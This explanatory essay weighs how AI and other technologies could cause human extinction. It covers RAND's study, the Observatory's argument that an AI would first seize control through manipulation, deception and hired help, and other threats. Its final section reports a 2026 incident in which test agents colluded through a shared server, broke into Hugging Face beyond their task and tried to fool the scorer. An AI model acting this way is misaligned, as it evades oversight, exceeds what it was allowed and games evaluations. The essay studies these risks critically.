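Almost everyone accepts that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. That depends on how much of a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm strong enough to carry smoke that high, and how much soot would be washed out by rain on the way up. The National Academies' committee reviewed the research without doing its own modelling or taking a side. It found that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next and are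 especially large for fires and emissions and for how societies would react.

The committee did criticise some of the starting assumptions. Many earlier studies modelled wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half seemed more likely. The largest of the committee's own scenarios for future research uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest war.

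American bombers burned large parts of 69 Japanese cities in 1945, but records from the time are too poor to show whether the smoke cooled the climate. An anonymous commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Los Alamos model cannot reproduce the smoke plume that rose over Hiroshima. The comment is weak evidence, but this would be a serious defect in a model whose main purpose is to predict how high smoke rises.

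The effects of smaller wars are hard to predict too. The researchers at Exeter expect years of severe climate disruption from a regional war. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025) reports warming over land in simulations with 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot.

Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgement, since the laboratories design the weapons and a severe nuclear winter would make a first strike look suicidal. This is a good reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't show that Reisner's estimate is wrong. Ross also accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

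The dispute over soot changes the estimated death toll by billions, but it matters much less for whether humanity would go extinct. Even if Xia's team is right, a great many people would survive, and more would survive if the weapons laboratories are right.

### Why RAND expects survivors of a nuclear war

In RAND's analysis, Vermeer imagines an AI system that could use nuclear weapons differently from a government, by launching every warhead and aiming them at the places with the most to burn. He says that even then the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The explosions could not directly hit everyone, and some people would survive the fallout and the cold.

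Something smaller than the asteroid might also kill everyone, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. But *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, notes that some researchers think a few human populations would survive even an impact of that size. The review concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

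That conclusion applies to the weapons that exist now. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and could build that many again. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, another forum post, covers only present risks, as its author promised to make clear after a reader pointed out that future arsenals might be larger or different.

A society that had lost its hospitals, harvests and governments after one catastrophe would be much less able to deal with an epidemic, and RAND acknowledges that the next catastrophe might kill off a small surviving population. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the researchers add that a capable enemy might combine several methods. No single method would then have to kill everyone, which weakens any argument based on examining weapons one at a time,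 including much of RAND's own.

### Pathogens and the arithmetic of survivors

Disease has killed a larger share of some populations than any war has. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas may have killed 90 percent of the people already living there, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. If a new disease killed 90 percent of people alive today, about 820 million would remain.

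Vermeer considers a far worse disease that kills 99.99 percent of humanity, which would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. To leave fewer than, say, 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million. Each additional "9" in the percentage reduces the number of survivors by nine tenths.

The location of survivors matters as much as their number. If an infection reached everybody and one person in 10,000 recovered, about 800,000 people would survive worldwide, but a town of 20,000 would have only two survivors. Those two might be old, ill or unable to find anyone else, so a population scattered this way could be in more danger than its total suggests.

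If the disease instead killed everyone it infected but never reached one person in 10,000, the number of survivors would be the same, but many of them would probably live together in remote places, with their families, tools and food supplies intact. A few islands that closed their harbours in time could contain enough people to continue the species, so a disease that kills everyone it infects would not necessarily cause extinction.

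In RAND's analysis, whether humanity would survive engineered pathogens depends on isolated communities. The team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and an AI system would then have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means. Its success would depend on its ability to find and reach them all, rather than on the disease.

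RAND could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and they think engineered diseases would be most dangerous in combination with other disasters.

Isolation also works better against some biological threats than others. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research to create "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made one. The biologists feared that such bacteria could spread through the environment and infect animals, plants and people. If that happened, avoiding other people might not be enough to prevent infection.

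### Greenhouse gases

Vermeer does not think ordinary global warming would kill everyone, even if AI made it faster, because people would move to places that were still habitable, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team calculated that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people produce each year could make the entire planet uninhabitable.

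The report calls warming from greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It is the only one of the three scenarios in which people would eventually have nowhere to hide, because the heat would reach even islands that could close their harbours to a disease.

The danger from greenhouse gases would develop more slowly than a war. Someone would have to run large chemical plants for a long time without others discovering their purpose or stopping them. Governments already monitor the atmosphere, and RAND thinks an AI system would have to evade this monitoring to succeed.

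The researchers admit it is unclear how AI would help with any of this. A government with a large chemical industry could presumably do it without AI, although no government has an obvious reason to. The finding supports part of Sotos's case, because inventing the means of extinction may not take a superior mind. It also gives some support to those who fear superintelligence. People have so far been safe from this threat largely because nobody wants to carry it out, and a superintelligence might want to.

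### The four things an AI system would need

RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical factories
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without people to support it

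Vermeer says that the attempt would fail if even one were missing. He also thinks someone might create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and mentions that developers have already seen AI systems capable of deception.

The first condition is reasonable if "objective" includes instrumental goals, which are steps towards some other goal. If it covers only extinction pursued for its own sake, the condition leaves out the cases that most worry Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, who mostly fear a system that kills people as a side effect of something else or because they are in its way. RAND replies that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing because each would require somebody to deal with the last survivors or keep a huge industrial project secret. But a system could still adopt extinction as an instrumental goal, for example as a step towards better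 rainfall forecasts.

The second and third conditions partly overlap, because a system that can persuade people may not need direct control of anything. RAND considered three ways AI might bring about nuclear war: a government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make them, or it might take over the systems without permission. If AI deceived those people, human officers would do everything that required physical access.

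The fourth is probably the most demanding. It extends Richards and his co-authors' point about dependence on people to the end of the process. A pandemic that killed most people would also kill those who kept the AI system running, so the system would probably stop working before it could go after the last remote communities.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and researching AI safety. The first three would help protect people no matter who was trying to kill them. He does not conclude that people should stop developing AI, because they care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. His argument against stopping is weaker, since it depends on how large the benefits are and how likely the catastrophe is, and the RAND study measured neither.

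### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, responded to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argues that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to their three methods. Its main objection is that they had the order of events wrong, because an AI system would first take control and could then kill people by any means and over any length of time.

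RAND was asking how a machine could kill everyone, but conquerors seldom kill everybody in the country they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had a population of 9 million, then surrendered. By this reckoning, the Dutch lost control of their country after the deaths of only about 0.01 percent of the population.

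The percentage is misleading because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the surrender. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that had already entered much of their country and could occupy the rest. They regained their country five years later with the help of allies whom Germany had not defeated. If a machine took over the whole planet, nobody would be left to liberate it, which makes the outcome the Observatory fears worse, but the machine would need some equivalent of the occupying army.

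The Observatory suggests several ways a superintelligence could kill everyone. The machine could manipulate the media until people no longer wanted to resist, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed. Once in control, it could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory thinks humans would probably never regain control, so the machine would have billions of years to kill everyone.

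One reader objected that this changes the criterion, because RAND had deliberately studied techniques for causing extinction. The reader added that losing control of the world does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing the last survivors. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can, by definition, do whatever they want with it.

The Observatory has changed the question, as the reader says, but there is a good reason to change it. The survivors in RAND's scenarios need to be able to hide, organise and defend themselves, and they need the attacker to run out of time or electricity. A ruler with plenty of time could prevent them from organising. The greenhouse-gas scenario would also be much easier to carry out for a system that no longer had to hide anything.

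But the definition assumes too much of what the argument has to show, because human rulers have always depended on people who could refuse their orders. If "control" means that nobody can refuse, extinction becomes possible, but it is difficult to show how a machine would get that kind of control. The Observatory admits that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

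### How much the two sides disagree

RAND asked whether particular weapons could kill everyone while people were still free to resist, and the Observatory asked what could happen after people had lost that freedom. One can consistently believe that the weapons would leave survivors and that a machine already governing those survivors could eventually kill them. RAND treats loss of control as a separate subject. Another of its reports, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), discusses how governments and developers should prepare for it.

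They also disagree about what counts as a disaster, since a permanent loss of control would already be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Rotterdam is a much better analogy for that outcome than for extinction. RAND's stricter standard suits a study of extinction, but its findings don't estimate the whole danger.

More research could partly answer RAND's question. Better models of burning cities would narrow the estimates of how severe a famine could be, and a study of remote communities could show how many would survive for decades without trade, medicine or spare parts. One well-supported scenario in which even these communities died out would refute the hypothesis, and RAND thinks its own work on greenhouse gases may have come close to providing such a scenario.

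The Observatory's question is harder to study, but both accounts depend on RAND's fourth condition. However much time it had, a machine that ruled the world would have to keep the people it needed alive until other machines could replace them. If machines could never fully replace people, the Observatory's argument would still give reason to fear permanent subjugation, but little reason to fear deliberate extermination.

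## Could nanomachines or robots kill everyone without superior intelligence?

The weapons in RAND's study depend on people to maintain missiles, run chemical plants or supply a hostile computer with power. A machine that could build copies of itself from soil or leaves would not need this help, even if it were no more intelligent than a bacterium. This is why some engineers feared tiny self-replicating machines long before most people had heard of superintelligence.

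Technology can do great harm without a mind. Landmines kill farmers decades after a war because they still work as designed. Small drones are so cheap that armies use them up by the million. The damage from mines and drones is limited by how many people make, but a machine that copies itself has no such limit. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many". He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where a program that copies itself can at worst disable the network. He thought uncontrolled copying could do far more damage in the physical world.

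### Drexler's replicator

Joy was building on the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made self-replicating nanomachines famous. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description of one. It is a sort of factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts that deliver molecules, robot arms about a hundred atoms long that position them, and a tape that holds instructions. Drexler estimated that the parts would total fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin. Placing a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as fast-growing bacteria take.

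If a machine and its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, in ten hours. Drexler warned that tough machines of this kind could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust in days. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

Suppose the first machine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a bacterium, and its descendants eventually weigh 10¹⁵ kg, which is close to the most that the carbon in all living things would allow. The number of doublings this takes is

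log₂(10¹⁵ / 10⁻¹⁵) = log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100

At 1,000 seconds each, 100 doublings take about 28 hours. There would be little to see for most of that time, because five and a half hours before the end the machines would weigh only about a millionth of their final total.

The answer depends heavily on how long a self-replicating machine would take to copy itself, which nobody has measured because nobody has built one. J. Storrs Hall describes a simple replicator that needs 100 billion steps to copy itself and takes a million steps per second. Each copy would take about 28 hours, so 100 doublings would take almost four months.

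Bacteria also give us reason to distrust the calculation. By the same arithmetic, the descendants of a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would outweigh all other life within a day and a half. This has not happened in more than three billion years because bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. Drexler replied that machines could be tougher than bacteria and eat almost anything. Toughness might protect them from predators, but they would still need food and energy.

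### What the sum leaves out

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), estimates how much these needs would slow the machines down. It assumes that the machines would consist largely of diamond-like carbon. Ordinary rock contains very little carbon and almost no usable energy. Living matter is about 23 percent carbon and can serve as fuel, so the machines would consume plants, animals and microbes and leave most of the planet alone.

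Living matter is short of some other ingredients. Sulphur is the scarcest relative to what the designs of the time required, and collecting enough of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Drexler's machine would then take about 11 hours to copy itself, and the 28 hours would become nearly seven weeks. A good designer might avoid much of this delay by choosing other materials.

The copies would also have to travel. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. Freitas calculates that releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would reduce this to 40 minutes. But somebody would have to organise a release on that scale, so the shorter time applies to a deliberate attack, not an accident in one laboratory.

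Waste heat is a more serious obstacle. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of nanomachines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, a little more than burning two kilograms of petrol. By his figures, the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If that doubling took 1,000 seconds, the machines would give off heat nearly 3,000 times as fast as the Earth receives energy from sunlight, and would burn the plants they needed as raw material.

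They could avoid this only by slowing down. To keep the Earth's surface below the boiling point of water, they would have to spread the last doubling over about 12 days. To limit warming to 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would immediately notice a rise of about that size.

Climatologists today would notice a much smaller rise in temperature. Limiting the warming to 0.4°C would make the process take roughly ten times as long, or nearly 17 years. The machines would then eat about 6 percent of all living matter per year. Freitas estimates that natural regrowth could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent per year, so the plants might grow back as fast as the machines ate them.

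This limit would matter much less for more efficient machines. If building a kilogram of them released only 0.1 megajoules of heat, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Plants and other organisms that capture carbon have had billions of years to become efficient, and they use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

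Freitas concludes that people would have time to detect the machines and respond in every scenario he examined. Peter McCluskey objected that the machines wouldn't need to digest everything they destroyed. They could turn a tenth of the living matter into copies and store the rest in a "stomach". They could then destroy living matter about ten times as fast while producing the same waste heat, so 20 months would become two.

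This is a good objection, and it is even stronger if the question is human extinction. Freitas's figures are for machines consuming all life on Earth. People would starve if the machines destroyed only crops and pasture, which make up a small part of all living matter, so the last human would die well before the machines finished.

His confidence about the response is also open to doubt, because he expects people to defend themselves with nanomachines as sophisticated as the ones attacking them. If the attacking machines were developed first, an early warning might not help much. His calculations are good evidence that grey goo could not consume the biosphere in a day, but much weaker evidence that people would survive it.

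But Freitas has another reason to think grey goo is not an urgent threat. A machine that could eat every kind of living matter would be extremely complicated, so he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would make one by accident. He expected the first dangerous replicators to be simpler. They would eat a single uniform material, such as road asphalt or tyre rubber, so they could wreck an economy but would not consume people.

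### Factories that stay where they are

Drexler later decided that useful nanotechnology would not need free-living replicators. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarizes the paper's message that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules.

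They had in mind a nanofactory, a machine fixed in one place that makes tiny parts and joins them into larger ones. It would need purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. One nanofactory could make the parts for a second, so output could still grow exponentially, but only while people kept supplying these inputs. A nanofactory left in a forest would do nothing. To operate there, a machine would need to move around, find its own fuel and raw materials, break down thousands of different substances and carry its own instructions. These abilities would add cost without helping it make products such as laptops.

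The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging how dangerous a machine is. That seems right, because a nanofactory that could make another nanofactory from piped chemicals would be much safer than a machine that reproduced slowly on fallen leaves.

Phoenix and Drexler's argument removes most of the reason to fear an accident, since no sensible manufacturer would build the dangerous kind of machine. Malice remains a danger, and they accepted that somebody could build a runaway replicator in principle, though it would be very difficult and bring little gain. They wanted governments to ban such machines, but worried more that states would use nanofactories to make large numbers of ordinary weapons.

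### What people have built so far

Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody is known to have built a nanofactory or an artificial nanomachine that can live and reproduce in the open. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) explains in its notes on a conversation with Drexler that "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science and tiny electronic devices. For example, sun cream sold as nanotechnology contains very small particles rather than nanomachines.

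Some research is closer to the original idea. Chemists have made molecules that rotate or move along a track, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2016. Other scientists fold DNA into tiny boxes and arms. In 2021 American researchers showed that small clumps of frog cells could sweep loose cells together into new clumps, which then did the same. But the researchers had to supply the loose cells in a dish, and the process stopped after a few rounds.

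Experts have also disagreed about whether Drexler's machine is possible. The chemist Richard Smalley, another Nobel laureate, argued that robot fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to release the atoms they carried. Drexler answered that his design did not need such fingers, and that the machinery inside living cells already builds complicated molecules precisely. Smalley replied that this machinery works in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make many of the materials Drexler wanted. Their exchange ended in 2003 without either man persuading the other.

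Cells are good evidence that self-replicating machines can exist at a microscopic scale, but not that anyone could make one out of diamond that outcompetes all other life.

### Mirror bacteria

The nearest real counterpart to grey goo is mirror bacteria, which biologists warned about in 2024. Some of those biologists had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves. All known life uses the same version of each main type of molecule, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite one.

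The biologists were worried because defences against bacteria depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might barely detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could therefore multiply in soil, water and people's bodies with much less to stop it than ordinary bacteria face.

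Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, because most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. They could use some simple nutrients without handedness, and a version that lived on light and carbon dioxide would need little else. How well they would grow outside a laboratory is uncertain, and an experiment to find out could be extremely dangerous.

Waste heat would offer almost no protection against mirror bacteria, because an infection can kill an animal even when the bacteria weigh very little compared with the animal. This is an extreme version of McCluskey's point about grey goo. A mirror bacterium would also be easier to design than Drexler's machine, because scientists could copy the plan of an existing bacterium with every part reversed. They would still have to make the parts and get them to work together as a living cell, which the scientists who gave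 the warning thought was probably at least a decade away.

Since 2024, researchers have discussed the danger at several international meetings, and many have agreed that nobody should create a mirror organism unless strong evidence shows it would be safe. They disagree more about where earlier research should stop. Mirror versions of single molecules cannot reproduce and might work as long-lasting medicines, but learning to make larger parts of a mirror cell could help someone build a complete one. No treaty deals specifically with mirror bacteria.

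It is unclear whether mirror bacteria could kill everyone. Some people might survive in sealed buildings with filtered air if they could grow food inside, but nobody has shown how many could do this or for how long. Still, mirror bacteria are a better reason than grey goo to think that something with no intelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

### Robots that malfunction

Robots are much larger than nanomachines and cannot feed or copy themselves. A factory robot that malfunctions may kill the person next to it, and a faulty self-driving car may kill several people. For a malfunction to threaten humanity, a huge number of robots would have to malfunction at the same time.

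Robots that share software could fail together. In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers within hours. A similar mistake in the software of an army's weapons could be far worse. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) discusses a suggestion by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger that command errors could lead autonomous armies to cause a global catastrophe, though they think such weapons are more likely to cause widespread instability.

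Ordinary robots also stop working unless people resupply them. A small attack drone usually flies for less than an hour on one battery and carries one explosive charge. Larger machines need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and mechanics. If an army's robots started killing the wrong people, its soldiers could stop refuelling and rearming them. The robots would kill many people before they ran out of fuel or ammunition, but not everyone on a continent.

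### Drones in human hands

A deliberate attack could involve far more robots than any malfunction would. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human orders. Weapons have had some of this ability since at least the Second World War, when navies used torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. A 2017 survey found 49 weapon systems in use that could attack targets without a human operator. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya.

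Maas and his co-authors judge it unlikely that swarms of these weapons could cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. That is far short of extinction, so their reasons apply even more strongly to the death of everyone.

One reason is cost. The physicist Anthony Aguirre imagined drones that cost $100 each and carry a small explosive charge. If half of them each killed one person, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. Aguirre doubled this to $40 million to cover delivery. Maas and colleagues compare that total with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a single North Korean nuclear warhead. States that already have nuclear weapons would therefore gain little from such drones, though a group that could not get plutonium might find them easier to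 obtain.

Another reason was the limited supply of drones, but the evidence for it is now outdated. It was a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. By its government's count, Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024. Most were cheap and many were simple, but the scenario requires drones of that kind.

If Aguirre's figures are extended to all 8.2 billion people, at two drones per person, killing everyone would take more than 16 billion drones and cost about $3.3 trillion, fairly close to what the world spends on its armed forces in a year. A country that made ten million drones a year would need more than 1,600 years to build that many. But mobile phone makers produce over a billion phones a year, and at that rate the drones would take 14 or 15 years.

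Money and factory space therefore do not rule out the attack. But the calculation assumes that people would not defend themselves, and that drones would work as well in mountain villages as in a crowded city. People would hide, block signals, put up nets and bomb the factories. The workers who made the drones would also be among the targets, and it is hard to see why they would keep working for 14 years. Turchin thinks drone swarms are unlikely to become an existential risk even if drones become much cheaper and defences lag behind, although he accepts that they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a global war.

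The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best evidence on drones used in very large numbers. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties and made it deadly to move near the front line. But many have missed because of jamming, bad weather or faults, and both armies have needed large numbers of people to build, repair, transport and operate them. Most of the killing by small drones has happened within a few dozen kilometres of the front. The war has shown that drones can kill huge numbers of soldiers, but nothing in it suggests that they could find and kill everyone.

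Drones might be more dangerous if terrorists used them to spread a pathogen or attack a nuclear power plant. Maas and his co-authors think these possibilities need more research, but the number of deaths would depend mostly on the pathogen or the fallout.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on a binding treaty. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The convention's expert group is due to report to a review conference in late 2026, and the Secretary-General has asked for a treaty by the end of that year.

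Many governments support banning autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and restricting other autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States and some other military powers have resisted a new treaty. Maas and his co-authors note that the debate has mostly been about legal and moral questions, such as whether letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. There has been less discussion of how many people such weapons could kill. A treaty could save many lives in ordinary wars without limiting how many drones a country may own, but that number matters more for the risk of a catastrophe.

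### Why a robot uprising is unlikely

In films such as *The Terminator*, robots turn against humanity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that nearly all serious writers on superintelligence reject this story because they expect the danger to come from indifference, not hatred.

Robots could kill people without hating them, but ordinary robots could not keep a war going. Factories around the world install roughly half a million industrial robots per year, and most of these are arms bolted to the floor, which could not seize a power station. Even robots that could walk and shoot would soon need batteries, motors and computer chips. These come from thousands of companies in many countries, and people do much of the work.

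If the robots killed these people, they would lose their supplies. If the robots let them live, the people could refuse to work or sabotage what they made. As long as robots depend on people in this way, there is a good reason to agree with Bostrom that such a war would be very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

### What superior intelligence would add

A superintelligence might be able to design machines that people can't. Freitas thought it would take a long and deliberate effort to build a replicator that could eat all living matter, and four decades of research have not produced one. If the main obstacle is the design, something far better at engineering might overcome it. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, greater intelligence would not help with that machine, although a superintelligence might find another one that worked. It would also have to obey the limits on energy and heat,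 but it could choose designs that worked within them, such as a replicator that killed people without eating the whole biosphere.

A superintelligence would probably need experiments and equipment to do this, so the sceptics' point about slow laboratory work applies here too. Mirror bacteria are a partial exception, because people already know roughly what to build. Superior intelligence might only speed up their creation, which human scientists could eventually achieve without it.

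Superior intelligence could also make robots independent of human workers. To be independent, robots would have to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops as well as the assembly lines. Together, these ordinary machines could make more of themselves using metal ores and sunlight, without needing to consume living things. They would multiply much more slowly than grey goo. If five million robots doubled in number every year, there would be as many robots as people in about 11 years.

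People may build much of this automated industry themselves, since automatic factories are profitable and many AI systems with roughly human ability might be able to run them. A superintelligence would add the ability to coordinate the whole system for its own purposes and to solve the many small problems that factories still need experienced workers to handle.

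## Does an intelligent opponent defeat the defences that protect survivors?

Engineers who know the highest level a river has reached can build a flood wall a metre higher and expect it to hold in most years, because the river will not rise further in response. But burglars adapt to defences, so if a householder fits a better lock on the front door, they may try a window, come back when nobody is home, or pretend to be from the gas company.

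Blast, soot and fallout do not adapt to the defences people build against them. Pathogens adapt in a limited way, since a virus can evolve to get round a vaccine, but only through mutations that happen to help it spread at the time. A superintelligence that was trying to kill people would look for ways past their defences, and it would be far more capable than anyone defending against it.

Preparing to shut down a dangerous AI system might also make it act sooner, whereas building a flood wall doesn't make the flood come sooner. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, so each side might have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. But people can sometimes deceive or threaten an intelligent opponent, or bargain with it, which they can't do with a flood.

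### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain why so few disasters threaten the whole species. They divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience is whatever keeps some people alive after a global catastrophe and lets them rebuild, such as stored food or a home far from everyone else. A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability of doing so is

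p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose that each of the three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All three then fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that an intelligent opponent also gets past prevention one time in ten, but that whatever it learns or captures by doing so gives it an even chance of defeating each of the other two layers. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in a thousand. The opponent is 25 times as likely to get past all three layers, although it is no better at getting past prevention. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real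 ones.

The formula works as well for an opponent as for a flood, because g and e are conditional probabilities, each the chance that a layer fails once the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the rates at which each defence fails by itself would be a mistake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered how the layers affect one another.

Defences can also fail together even when no opponent intends it. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway at an airport congested with traffic diverted by a terrorist attack on another airport. Because of the congestion, aircraft could not use separate routes for taxiing and taking off. The attackers had not planned the collision. An intelligent opponent can search for weaknesses that several defences share, whereas an accident hits them only by chance.

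How well response and resilience would work against an intelligent opponent affects what people should do now. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually recommend spending on every layer. They make an exception when a probability is close to 1 and hard to reduce, as when a large asteroid has already hit and little can stop the damage from becoming global. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly defeat both response and resilience should put nearly all their effort into prevention. MIRI's position is close to this, while Narayanan and Kapoor put much more weight on resilience.

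### Finding the last survivors

An opponent might make the most difference to resilience. A disaster that is not everywhere at once, and that people do not carry with them, would reach everyone on Earth only by extraordinary luck. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore set luck aside and use "agency risk" for cases where someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an actor could anticipate and respond to people's survival plans.

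A pandemic might leave 100 isolated communities uninfected after its first months, each with a 90 percent chance of eventually catching the disease from a passing boat or traveller. If these chances are independent, the probability that the disease reaches all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a hostile machine searches for the communities and has a 99 percent chance of reaching each one, the probability that it reaches all of them is about 37 percent.

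The search makes extinction nearly 14,000 times as likely in this invented example, which supports those who fear an intelligent opponent. But even a machine that failed only once in a hundred attempts would usually miss somebody. It could try again only if it kept running after the collapse of the society that supplied its electricity.

Shelters raise a similar problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a proposal for isolated underground refuges that are always occupied, which might help against an intelligent opponent as well as a disease. A refuge can keep out a disease even if everyone knows where it is, but it would be much safer from an opponent if its location weren't stored on any computer.

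### The attack on Hugging Face

No AI system is known to have tried to defeat humanity's defences, so the nearest evidence comes from systems that got past companies' defences. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into software in a specified way and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

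Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied their software.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got into parts of its live systems and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private collections of code. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6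 Sol, which was already public.

The agents do not seem to have been trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It also reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR later concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

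METR's explanation fits the facts better, because most of the agents already had the right answers. They had worked these out by cheating, and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours joined in. One reason was a general tendency to help their "peers", as METR puts it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, points out that at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused.

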